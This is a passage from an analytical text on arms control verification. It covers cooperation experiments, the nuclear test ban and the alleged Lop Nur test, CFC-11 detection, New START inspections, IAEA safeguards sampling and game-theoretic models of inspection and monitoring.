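Talk alone more than tripled the yield, although players could not enforce their agreements and saw only the group's total investment, so they knew that somebody had cheated but not who. This is good evidence for the managerial view. When players had ten tokens each, which limited how much anyone could overinvest, repeated discussion brought groups close to the maximum yield. With 25 tokens the temptation was larger, players broke their agreements in about 13 per cent of decisions, and yields stayed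 further below the maximum despite discussion. Groups that agreed on a system of fines cut that rate to 4 per cent and rarely had to impose them.

Fines without discussion were nearly useless. Players could now see what each person had invested, but they had no agreed standard to judge it by, and their fines used up most of their gains.

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) allowed no discussion. In groups of four, each player received 20 tokens a round and could keep them or contribute them to a common project. Each contributed token paid 0.4 to every player, so the group received 1.6 in total while the contributor lost 0.6. The groups played ten rounds in which they could not punish anyone and ten in which players saw one another's contributions and could then pay to reduce a particular player's earnings.

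Players who stayed in the same group contributed 38 per cent of their tokens without punishment and 85 per cent with it. When the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, the figures were 19 and 58 per cent. Players in the reshuffled groups paid to punish others even though they had no prospect of benefiting if those players later contributed more. Some people evidently want to punish free riders, which eases the problem of credible threats from the previous section, at least among individuals.

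Neither experiment gave exposure much chance to work by itself, since nobody in Fehr and Gächter's groups knew who the others were. Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2003), in *Monetary and Nonmonetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*, came closer by letting players send points that expressed disapproval and cost nobody anything. At first these points raised contributions about as much as fines did, but fines produced more cooperation over the following rounds. Shame seems to have an effect that fades if nothing follows it. It is hard to judge how far this carries over to governments. Unlike anonymous students, they have reputations to protect, but they can also deny everything and wait for attention to move on.

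### Withdrawals that nobody verified

In the autumn of 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union began withdrawing thousands of short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty, inspections or penalties. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land-based missiles, and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked Moscow to do the same but did not wait for an answer. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992.

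This looks like an assurance game. The order of events supports that reading, because a government that badly wanted such weapons would not have given them up first. Both sides had their own motives. Washington feared that Soviet warheads would go astray as the country broke up, and Moscow wanted to bring them home from republics about to become independent. With the Warsaw Pact gone, American commanders had little use for artillery shells that would have exploded on German soil. Bush did keep American nuclear bombs for aircraft based in Europe as insurance.

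Observation had very little to do with the large withdrawals. The two governments had not agreed on any way to count each other's warheads or watch their destruction, and outside estimates of the Soviet stock in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 to more than 21,000. The withdrawals took place anyway, so good monitoring cannot have been necessary for them. But the parties had no way to settle later doubts. In 2004 an American official complained that Russia had not done everything it had promised, and Russian officials replied that the initiatives had been gestures of goodwill and not obligations. With no agreed starting figure and no inspections, neither side could prove its case, and the United States was still making the complaint in 2020.

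### A test ban that is not in force

States have carried out almost no nuclear tests for a generation, even though the treaty banning them is not yet in force. The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. By its thirtieth anniversary, 179 states had ratified it, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). It cannot enter into force until 44 named states have all ratified it, and nine of them have not. The United States and China signed but never ratified, and Russia rescinded its ratification in 2023, according to an article carried by Jewish World Review. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, and China's last acknowledged test was in 1996.

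Since India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, North Korea has been the only state to test openly. The treaty's monitoring organisation, the CTBTO (2026), detected all six of its explosions. North Korea announced the tests itself and wanted the world to believe it had the bomb, so near-certain discovery did not deter it. The Chayeses' argument about discovery applies only to violators that want to hide what they are doing.

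The restraint may be in the larger powers' own interest. American scientists have data from more than 1,000 tests and can study warheads by simulation, while China has carried out 45 tests. Experts quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if the United States returned to full testing, others would follow and could catch up. This could be an assurance game, in which Washington prefers that nobody tests. It could equally be a prisoner's dilemma in which fear of retaliation deters testing, since the harm the experts describe would come from how rivals respond.

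The restraint has been under pressure since President Trump announced on 30 October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. He accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the senior American arms control official, alleged that China had set off a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and muffled it in an underground cavity. This was the first time Washington had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory, whereas a 2019 report had expressed only "concerns" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

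The evidence is a tremor of magnitude 2.75 near Lop Nur, China's old test site. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, though independent experts did not immediately agree. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge. The CTBTO found two events twelve seconds apart, both far below the size at which its network can reliably identify a nuclear test, and said it could not confidently determine their cause from its data.

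China's ambassador in Vienna had already argued that the accusation was "completely groundless" because the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026). He called it a pretext for the United States to start testing again and urged the five recognised nuclear powers to renew their moratorium. But on 30 September the US NNSA (2026), which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, wrote that the United States had "determined" that China tested. The agency had just set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of muffled blasts.

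An inspection at Lop Nur might have settled the matter in 2020, but the treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from a Polish research institute, observed that no other government had confirmed the American claim, and that it is now hard to confirm or refute because time has passed and there were no inspections. The CTBTO still trains its inspectors, and in November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in an exercise in Namibia. In an interview published as Kommersant's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026), the organisation's head said he was alarmed by states contemplating a return to testing.

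Arden's false alarm fairly describes what has happened. Weak evidence can reassure a state that already trusts its rival and frighten one that does not, and the same two tremors have done both. The value of a hidden test also matters. According to the American scientific assessment that Liang cites, a country could use explosions below 100 tonnes for safety tests and simple low-yield designs, while larger ones, up to 1,000 tonnes, could help it improve its weapons further. If China did test at the lowest yields, its gain was modest and the United States could wait years before responding, though a secret series of larger tests would be more serious.

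Russia has made its restraint conditional. Its foreign ministry said on 24 September that Russia still observed the voluntary nuclear test moratorium that the Soviet Union began in 1990 (Moskva 24, *МИД заявил, что Россия продолжает соблюдать добровольный мораторий на ядерные испытания*, 2026). On 15 November its envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, repeated that Russia would respond in kind if the United States or anyone else tested, and said Washington had no proof against either Russia or China (Kashevarova, *Ульянов*, 2026). He still described such a test as something responsible governments could prevent.

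So three decades of near-complete restraint have rested on more than observation. Each large power has also known that the others could resume testing if it did, and the UN's disarmament chief warned in August that a single resumption could set off reciprocal tests. Governments have made some attempt to close the gap in observation. Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in October, in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, that the Trump administration was pressing for such visits. In November the United States, China and Russia agreed to talks on preventing nuclear proliferation but announced no new arms control agreement, according to the Associated Press's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* (2026).

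### The banned gas from eastern China

The best case for exposure comes from outside arms control. CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam, destroys the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments required all countries to stop producing it by 2010. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) found that annual emissions after 2012 were about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, higher than before, although governments were reporting almost no production.

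In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese foam companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11. Rigby and colleagues then used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei (*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, 2019).

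Chinese authorities inspected foam makers, closed illegal plants and prosecuted some of the people responsible. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and by 2019 emissions from eastern China had returned to their pre-2013 level. No state had imposed sanctions on China. The rise had gone undetected for about six years. Such a delay would have been disastrous with a secret missile force, but it did limited harm here because the ozone layer recovers over decades.

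The Chayeses would have predicted something close to this. A government had failed to control activity in its territory, outsiders showed it the evidence, and it fixed the problem. Downs and colleagues would point out that the protocol had asked little of governments, because most of the cuts in emissions had come before ratification. They drew on economists who thought it largely formalized reductions that polluters were already willing to make. Beijing had little to gain from the illegal production and a reputation to lose, and it had accepted international money to phase the gas out.

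The factory owners were the ones with a real incentive to cheat, because the banned gas was cheap and effective, but they faced an enforcer at home. Once scientists had exposed the emissions, Chinese inspectors could enter the plants and Chinese courts could send the owners to prison. If the government itself had ordered the production, the same measurements would have exposed it, but nobody outside China would have had the power to shut the factories.

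## How violations are detected

Scientists could trace the banned gas to eastern China because the wind carried it to their instruments in South Korea and Japan. Missiles and plutonium mostly stay where they are stored, so a state that wants to know how many missiles or how much plutonium a rival has must photograph the sites from above, detect the shock of a test, send people to count, or compare the rival's records with its actual stocks. How well these methods work depends largely on what the rival is trying to hide.

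### Counting silos from space

In arms talks between 1946 and 1970, the United States insisted on some form of inspection inside the Soviet Union, which Moscow usually called an excuse for espionage. *The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977) describes how satellites ended the deadlock. Nikita Khrushchev suggested in 1963 that satellites could replace inspectors under a test ban. In 1967 Paul Warnke, a senior Pentagon official, said publicly that the United States could rely on its own equipment, and by the second half of 1968 his government was privately ready to do so.

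In SALT I, each side promised to use its own national technical means to check compliance, and not to interfere with the other side's means or deliberately hide things from them. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that such promises rule out actions like jamming a satellite or putting nets over a mobile missile. But the *Interim Agreement* did not require either side to change its current practices in construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul, so a shipyard that already worked under cover could keep doing so. Perry reports that Americans came to think the Soviet Union was taking unfair advantage of this exemption.

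Analysts counted launchers using photographs, radar tracks and the radio signals that missiles send during test flights. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, said in 1972 that photographic satellites were the primary means of verifying the new agreement (The Space Review reproduces his speech). The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990), a study for the US Congress, quotes a Soviet general who put the resolution of satellite images at 20 to 30 centimetres, enough to see every player on a football pitch.

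The missiles of the time were launched from large, fixed silos that satellite cameras could easily find, and the number of silos was a fair guide to the number of missiles ready for launch. Counting the missiles themselves would have been much harder, so the negotiators limited silos instead. *The Fateful Illusions of SALT II*, an article attacking the next treaty, pointed out that a satellite cannot photograph through the roof of a missile plant, that the Soviet Union often moved missiles out at night in random batches, and that thick cloud frequently covered its four main plants.

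The drawback was that SALT I did not stop either side from building extra missiles and storing them. But a limit on missiles alone could have been worse. When the Reagan administration proposed cuts in missiles, the Congressional Research Service (1982) warned that leaving the empty launchers in place would create "a large potential for cheating" by secretly reloading them.

The same reasoning shaped the smaller rules. A wider silo can hold a bigger missile, so the parties agreed not to enlarge any silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15 per cent. Perry thought that later Soviet changes to silos were fairly slight and that Moscow obviously assumed the Americans would notice them. But the two sides could not agree on mobile launchers, the weapon satellites were worst at counting, so the agreement set no limit on them. Six days before the signing, the United States withdrew its proposal to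 ban them and said only that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

Perry also doubted that eventual detection was enough. A new strategic weapon takes years to build, and a state caught after it has deployed part of the force may already have gained most of what it wanted. The side that discovers a violation also has to reveal what it knows if it wants the violation to stop, and may reveal how it found out.

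### Picking up nuclear tests

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground for thousands of kilometres, so a state can detect one without observing the test site. The test-ban treaty's International Monitoring System will have 321 sensor stations and 16 laboratories when it is complete, and about 90 per cent of it was working by 2023.

| Sensor | Planned stations | What it picks up | Where it struggles |
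|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Vibrations in the ground | Small or muffled explosions, which can look like earthquakes or mining blasts |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans | Explosions far inland |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-frequency sound in the air | Deep underground explosions |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and gases | Tests that do not leak |

A vibration reaches nearby seismic stations before distant ones, and analysts use the differences in arrival time to locate its source. They then use the pattern of the vibrations to help tell an explosion from an earthquake, because an explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while an earthquake comes from rock slipping along a fault. The pattern doesn't show whether an explosion was nuclear. For that, analysts need radioactive material, which they can trace back to a rough area by running a model of the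 world's winds in reverse.

The designers aimed to detect explosions of about one kiloton, equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT, anywhere in the world. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima was about 15 times as powerful. In well-covered regions, the network can detect smaller explosions. In August 1997, a magnitude 3.3 tremor near Russia's Arctic test site looked at first like a secret test, but the stations helped locate it under the Kara Sea, and it turned out to be an earthquake. An unmuffled nuclear explosion of that magnitude would have yielded less than 100 tonnes.

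A state can weaken the seismic signal of a nuclear test by setting off the device in a large underground cavity. Critics of the test ban treaty argued in the 1990s that a test of several kilotons could escape the monitoring network this way. But it would be hard to hide the digging from satellites and keep all the gas inside the cavity. There is real doubt, though, about detecting explosions well below a kiloton, as the dispute over the two small events near Lop Nur shows.

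The six North Korean tests were easier to detect, even the first, in 2006, which probably yielded less than one kiloton. Seismic stations registered them within minutes, but the radioactive evidence was patchy. After the 2006 test, traces of xenon gas reached a station in northern Canada about two weeks later. After the 2009 test the network found none, and in 2013 almost eight weeks passed before a Japanese station detected some. The delays mattered little because North Korea announced its tests. If a state denied testing, other countries might know within hours that there had been an explosion but wait weeks for proof that it was nuclear, or never get it.

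Inspectors could fill part of this gap if the treaty came into force. They would look for aftershocks, radioactive gas and the rubble-filled cavity that an underground test leaves, and could drill for samples. In 1979, before the network existed, an American satellite recorded what may have been a nuclear explosion over the southern ocean, and Baker still describes the evidence about this "Vela incident" as mixed.

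### Counting missiles and warheads on the ground

The INF Treaty, START and New START allowed inspectors into missile bases to test the other side's declarations about its missiles. Woolf explains that the basic figures on how many missiles each side had came from those declarations and from satellites, not from the inspections.

A detailed declaration is much easier to test than a general one. Suppose Arden tells Borland only that it has 400 missiles. To prove this false, Borland would have to find more than 400. If Arden has to say how many missiles are at each base, a visit to a single base can expose a lie. The treaties therefore required each side to give the other a database of its weapons and their locations, and to report any changes. Under START, a side had to give at least 24 hours' notice before a mobile missile left its base for another site, and confirm its arrival within 48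 hours.

Each mobile missile also had a serial number, which the treaties call a unique identifier. Without one, Arden could show the same missile at two bases, or keep 20 extra missiles and rotate them through bases that never held more than the legal number at once. The Office of Technology Assessment called this "hot bunking". If an inspector finds a missile whose number belongs elsewhere or is not on the list, that is a violation even if the total is correct.

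The United States wanted to start counting mobile missiles at the factory. Under the INF Treaty and START, up to 30 monitors lived beside a missile assembly plant in the other country. They did not enter the plant, but a fence surrounded it, and every vehicle big enough to carry a missile had to leave through one gate, where the monitors could measure it, weigh it and, if necessary, X-ray it. The American team at Votkinsk, in Russia, stayed until December 2009. One inspector recalled that the work was very monotonous and that months could pass without a missile to inspect.

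New START dropped this arrangement. By then Russia was adding only six or seven missiles a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s. It only had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant. Critics objected that the United States would lose its independent count of new missiles and depend on serial numbers supplied by Russia. American negotiators replied that 15 years of inspections under START had left far less room for a hidden stockpile. Both points seem fair. The new rules were adequate because the old ones had already established how many missiles Russia had. A treaty between rivals without that history would need something closer to the fence at Votkinsk.

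New START also extended serial numbers to all the missiles and heavy bombers it covered, and it allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten of these, called Type One, were for bases with weapons ready for use, and eight, called Type Two, were for places that held only weapons not ready for use, such as storage and repair sites (Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance, *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, 2012).

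On a Type One inspection of a missile base, the inspectors received a list of the missiles there and the number of warheads on each. They chose one missile, and the hosts opened it. The hosts could cover the warheads to protect their design, but they had to cover each one separately so that the inspectors could count them and check the total against the number declared for that missile. The earlier START treaty attributed the same number of warheads to every missile of a given type, and inspectors could confirm only that the missile they inspected did not carry more.

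Ten missiles a year is a small sample, but the hosts did not know which missiles the inspectors would choose. Suppose one in ten of Arden's missiles carries extra warheads, and Borland picks ten at random over the year. The chance that none of the ten has extra warheads is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35 per cent, so Borland has a 65 per cent chance of catching Arden within a year and a 96 per cent chance within three. If only one missile in fifty carries extra warheads, the chance of catching Arden falls to 18 per cent within a year and 45 per cent within three. In the earlier model, even an 18 per cent chance would have been enough to deter two patient rivals from cheating, provided that Borland was sure to respond.

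In New START's first 11 months, the parties exchanged more than 1,700 notifications, and the United States carried out 16 inspections and Russia 17. Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in the negotiations, told senators that each side would know the other had "a significant capability to uncover discrepancies", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*.

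New START inspectors could visit only sites on the agreed list, so detecting missiles hidden elsewhere depended on satellites and spies. Inspections still helped indirectly, because a state that cannot mix illegal missiles with legal ones has to build separate garages, workshops and roads for them and train separate crews, all in secret. The Office of Technology Assessment expected satellites to have a better chance of detecting this second infrastructure than a few extra missiles at a busy base. It judged "anytime, anywhere" inspections impractical because of the burden on the inspected side.

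### Accounting for uranium and plutonium

The IAEA has a harder tracking task because uranium and plutonium have civilian uses and come as powders, liquids and gases as well as solid fuel. Its safeguards resemble an audit. According to Baker, a state declares its nuclear facilities and their designs, and the operators keep accounts of all nuclear material that enters, leaves or stays. IAEA inspectors then check the accounts against the material by counting and weighing containers, measuring their radiation and sending samples to a laboratory.

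Inspectors cannot watch every container in person, so they put seals on some and point cameras at others. If the seals are intact and the cameras have recorded no movement, the earlier measurements still hold. The seals have features that are hard to copy, because otherwise a thief could cut one off and attach a duplicate. Inspectors also check that the building matches its declared design and has no unexplained pipes or doors.

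An audit needs a standard for how much missing material matters. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", its estimate of what a state needs for one nuclear weapon. This is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It is 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel of power reactors, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. Critics argue that a competent designer could manage with an eighth to a half as much.

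The agency also sets timeliness goals, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. Inspectors aim to detect a diversion within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for spent reactor fuel, and a year for material that must still be enriched or irradiated in a reactor. These goals are based on the response window, but they cover only detection and leave no time for deciding how to respond. Critics add that modern centrifuges enrich uranium much faster than the plants for which the agency set these goals.

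Most checks rely on random samples. Suppose a store holds 100 sealed cans, the operator has emptied ten and filled them with sand, and inspectors open 20 cans at random. The chance that the first can is genuine is 90 in 100. If it is, the chance for the second is 89 in 99, and so on down to 71 in 81 for the twentieth. Multiplying these gives a 9.5 per cent chance that all 20 cans are genuine, so the inspectors have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one false can.

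| False cans out of 100 | Chance of finding at least one with 20 checks | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 20 |
| 5 | 68% | 37 |
| 4 | 60% | 44 |
| 1 | 20% | 90 |

Inspectors use the significant quantity to choose the row. If each can holds 2 kg of plutonium, a state needs the contents of four cans for one weapon, and inspectors must check 44 cans to have a 90 per cent chance of catching it. Baker reports that the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance with the most sensitive materials. Going much higher would be expensive and add little.

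The operator could instead remove 80 grams from every can, which also adds up to 8 kg. A quick weighing might miss this, but a precise laboratory measurement of almost any can would reveal it. The inspectors therefore make rough measurements of many cans and very careful ones of a few.

Plants that process material in bulk are harder to monitor because inspectors have to measure liquids rather than count items. Suppose a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and inspectors can measure the flow to within 1 per cent. The uncertainty is then 80 kg, enough for ten weapons, so a state could take enough for one weapon and the loss would fall within the margin of error. Cameras, design checks and automatic instruments reduce the danger, but they have to detect the removal itself because the accounts may never show a loss.

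These methods have a good record. Baker finds no case in about 50 years of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, the standard agreements for NPT members without nuclear weapons. This may be because safeguards deter diversion, or because states that wanted a bomb had an easier way to get one.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

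The 90 per cent in the example above is the chance of finding a false can among the 100 on the operator's list. If the operator has another store that isn't on the list, opening all 100 cans and finding every one genuine would not help the inspectors discover it.

Iraq showed how much inspectors could miss when their routine access was limited. It belonged to the NPT, and before the 1991 Gulf War inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where they checked the fuel and found it in order. Iraqi scientists were working on a secret weapons programme in neighbouring buildings, which inspectors had no routine right to enter, and at sites Iraq had never declared. By Baker's account, Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon, and outsiders learned how close only because a US-led coalition defeated it in a war fought for other reasons.

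The inspectors missed Iraq's hidden work because their agreements were meant to verify the material at known facilities, not because they were careless. The diplomats who drafted the standard agreement around 1970 had assumed that national intelligence agencies would find and report any secret plant, and that few states could build a complete set of nuclear facilities on their own. They also considered roaming inspectors politically unacceptable and knew of no good way for the IAEA to search for hidden sites. Some of these assumptions were reasonable at the time, but the intelligence agencies failed to uncover the extent of Iraq's programme.

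Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret nuclear facilities while under comprehensive safeguards, and the IAEA did not notice in time. The agency did better with North Korea, whose first declaration understated how much plutonium it had separated. Early inspections revealed the discrepancy because the violation had left traces at a declared site.

After 1991 the IAEA began using some powers it already had, such as taking environmental samples. In 1997 its governing board approved the Additional Protocol, a model for further agreements that states can choose to sign. A state that signs one must report much more about its nuclear activities, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make centrifuges. Inspectors may visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site. They may also ask to take samples almost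 anywhere in the country.

Sampling gives these visits much of their value. An inspector wipes a cloth over a bench or a ventilation duct, and a laboratory checks it for particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. Removing every particle from a building is very difficult. The reports also help, because a false account has to match shipping papers, interviews and purchases abroad. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, to shield radiation therapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as filtering acid.

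Inspectors still need to know where to take swipe samples. Baker concludes that they depend on tips from national intelligence agencies, for which the IAEA has no real substitute. An agency with satellites and spies can point to a suspicious building, but other states may not believe it. IAEA inspectors can then visit and produce evidence that more governments will accept. But if the intelligence agencies miss a plant, the inspectors will probably miss it too.

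By the end of 2025, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force. The protocol has no known major failure, but it has had few serious tests. Baker found only one state, Iran, that appeared to be pursuing a weapon while the protocol applied to it. Proving that a state has no hidden facilities is slow. For 2021, the IAEA had not finished checking for undeclared material or activities in 60 of the 132 states where it had the necessary powers.

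### Choosing when and where to inspect

The calculations so far have treated the cheater as passive, but a government that plans to cheat will study the inspectors' habits. If Borland visits Arden's plant on the first of every month, Arden can cheat on the second and clean up by the thirtieth. Game theorists call this an inspection game, in which each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and both sides know this.

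Suppose Borland inspects Arden for violations of an agreement. In any month, Arden gains 2 points by cheating undetected and loses 6 if an inspection catches it. Borland loses 1 point for each inspection, 10 for a violation that goes unnoticed, and 4 for one that an inspector catches. If Borland always inspects, Arden complies, so Borland could save the point by not inspecting, but then Arden would cheat. No fixed plan is stable, so both sides act unpredictably.

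If Borland inspects with probability p, cheating gains Arden nothing on average when

2(1 − p) = 6p,

which gives a p of 0.25. A random visit in one month out of four is enough to remove the temptation. More generally, the required probability is the gain from cheating divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. If being caught cost Arden nothing except the gain itself, Borland would have to inspect every single month.

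A stiffer penalty does not reduce cheating if Borland decides each month whether to inspect. If Arden loses 18 points when caught, Borland needs to inspect only one month in ten, but Arden still cheats in one month out of six, as before, because Borland responds to the higher penalty by inspecting less. Borland can prevent cheating by committing in advance to inspect slightly more than one month in four. If Arden knows Borland is bound to do this, Arden does best never to cheat, and Borland's average loss falls from 1.67 points a month to about 0.25.

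A government whose inspections find nothing year after year will be tempted to cut them back to save money or avoid diplomatic friction. This is a good reason to give inspections to an agency that works to fixed goals, as the IAEA does. New START gave each side the right to inspect but did not require it to, so inspections depended on the two governments choosing to continue them.

Random inspections should be more frequent at sites where a state would gain more by cheating. Suppose Arden would gain 6 points by cheating undetected at an enrichment plant and 2 at a fuel store, and would lose 6 if caught at either. To deter cheating, Borland then needs a 50 per cent chance of visiting the plant each month but only a 25 per cent chance of visiting the store. If it divided its visits equally, it would inspect either the plant too rarely or the store more often than it needed to.

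Random timing can also leave long gaps between inspections. With regular monthly visits, inspectors are never more than a month behind, but a violation that takes half a month to carry out and hide can fit between visits every time. If visits come at random and average one a month, they have a 39 per cent chance of interrupting that violation, but there is a 37 per cent chance that no inspector appears in a given month. The IAEA uses both kinds, with scheduled inspections to meet its timeliness goals and random ones to make it riskier to cheat between them.

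Advance notice of an inspection doesn't always give a state enough time to hide a violation. A day is little time to remove extra warheads from a missile when the state doesn't know which missile the inspectors will choose. It may be enough to remove a few pieces of laboratory equipment, which is partly why the IAEA takes swabs to detect traces of nuclear material left behind.

### Silos, mobile missiles and enrichment plants

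States have been best at detecting large objects that stay in one place. In the early 1980s the United States found, without an on-site inspection, that the Soviet Union was building a huge early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed such radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. Podvig and Woolf note that the Soviet Union called it a space-tracking radar, but the Soviets could not hide the building or its location. The United States raised the matter in 1983, years before the radar could have mattered militarily, if it ever would have.

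Detecting violations involving mobile missiles has depended much more on cooperation. Before START, the United States was unsure how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had produced. It gained confidence only after years of monitoring factories, checking serial numbers and receiving notifications. A complete ban makes detection easier because any missile of the forbidden type is a violation, wherever it is found. Even so, Washington did not publicly accuse Russia of testing a banned missile until 26 years after the INF Treaty came into force. Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate in that case, but the date of the accusation doesn't establish when Washington first knew, and it may have known earlier.

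Detection has been most uneven at nuclear plants. Inspectors can expect to notice the loss of one weapon's worth of solid material from a declared plant within months, but they have sometimes taken years to find undeclared plants, or learned of them from a war, a spy or a change of government. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest verification systems for each kind of treaty, but those systems faced only a handful of known serious attempts at evasion, and a perfect evasion would not appear in the record. There is some reason to think few such secrets remain, because a state that builds a bomb to deter its enemies usually wants them to know about it, and new leaders often reveal what their predecessors hid.

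Detection can also be slow, which is a separate problem from reliability. Israel destroyed a building in the Syrian desert with an airstrike in September 2007. More than three years later, the IAEA concluded that it had "very likely" been an undeclared nuclear reactor.

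## Why states refuse to be monitored

Arden could settle most doubts about its missiles by letting Borland's inspectors go wherever they liked. States rarely agree to this, even when they are complying, because an inspector looking for illegal missiles may also learn how to attack the base. This conflict between proving compliance and protecting secrets a rival could use is called the transparency–security trade-off. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, worked out when the trade-off makes an agreement impossible.

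### Two requirements that can conflict

In the model, one state, Arden, might arm, and another, Borland, might monitor it. They are dividing something both want, such as influence over a border region, worth a total of 1 point a year. Each year Borland moves first. It either offers Arden a share or ends the bargaining with a costly action, such as an attack or an arms build-up of its own. Arden decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can still invest in weapons at a cost of k.

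The investment succeeds with probability λ, and Arden then reveals its new weapons to demand a larger share. If the investment fails, Borland notices the attempt with probability τ. When Arden is closed, τ depends on Borland's own satellites and spies. Opening up raises τ, but it may also improve Borland's prospects in a conflict and worsen Arden's.

Without a deal, Arden stays closed to monitoring and arms, and Borland either tolerates this or acts first. Arden stays closed to protect its position in case of a fight, not to hide its arming, which Borland already expects. A deal would save both sides the cost of arming or conflict, and Borland could use the saving to offer Arden a better share for as long as Arden complied.

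The deal must first deter Arden from cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k.

Here S is the total saving from the deal, N is what Arden can expect from a conflict once it has armed, and P is what Arden gets if Borland catches and punishes it. The left side is the most Arden can lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is revealed, either because it succeeds in arming or because Borland detects it. The right side is Arden's expected gain from arming, minus the cost.

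The security requirement is that neither side does better by abandoning the deal openly:

W(τ) + [λN + (1 − λ)C − k/δ] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

W(τ) is what Borland could get by turning on Arden while Arden is open to inspection, using what its inspectors have learned. The bracketed term is what Arden could get by expelling the inspectors and then arming. C is Arden's payoff if that attempt fails. If W(τ) and the bracketed term add up to more than the total value to be divided, no split can satisfy both states.

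Suppose δ is 0.9, so the total is worth 10 points. Arming uses up 0.27 of Arden's points and has a 20 per cent chance of success each year. Without a deal the two would fight, leaving Borland with 5.5 points and Arden with 4. Once armed, Arden could expect 7 from a conflict. With its satellites alone, Borland has a 20 per cent chance of noticing a failed attempt to arm. The table shows what happens if each increase of 10 percentage points in the chance of detection also shifts some of the value of a conflict from Arden to Borland.

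| Points shifted to Borland | Lowest τ that deters Arden | Highest τ that is safe for Arden | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.04 | 58% | 70% | Yes |
| 0.10 | 80% | 40% | No |

The lowest useful τ increases down the table because Borland needs a larger share to stay in the deal, which leaves less to reward Arden. In the last row, Arden would have to accept twice as much detection as it can safely allow, so the two states fight, although both know that fighting wastes half a point.

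### What the model assumes about the response

The first row matters most for whether restraint needs an enforcer. If monitoring revealed only whether Arden was complying, some level of openness would always support a deal, even if detection were imperfect. The states would not have to trust each other or have a higher authority compel them. Arden would comply because Borland could see a violation and respond by withdrawing its concessions, arming or attacking. Observation would not be enough without that response, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

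Coe and Vaynman add that this holds even if Arden could arm fast and Borland would respond slowly. With perfect monitoring, if Borland discovers cheating, it is no worse off than if it had never signed.

That conclusion depends on the assumption that Arden can achieve little in a single round. In the example, if the yearly chance of success rises from 20 to 30 per cent, even certain detection of failed attempts no longer deters Arden, because it succeeds too often before Borland can act. Borland could repair the deal by reacting every month instead of every year, if it were able to. The result therefore assumes that a state has enough time to respond before a breakout succeeds, and a dangerous breakout may be too fast for that.

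They also assume that enough access can make detection nearly certain, which is more plausible for missiles than for germs. They leave out false alarms but acknowledge that frequent ones would make a deal harder. As in the repeated game, Borland's threat is believable unless Borland would rather forgive Arden and sign a new agreement.

### Battleships, armies and aircraft

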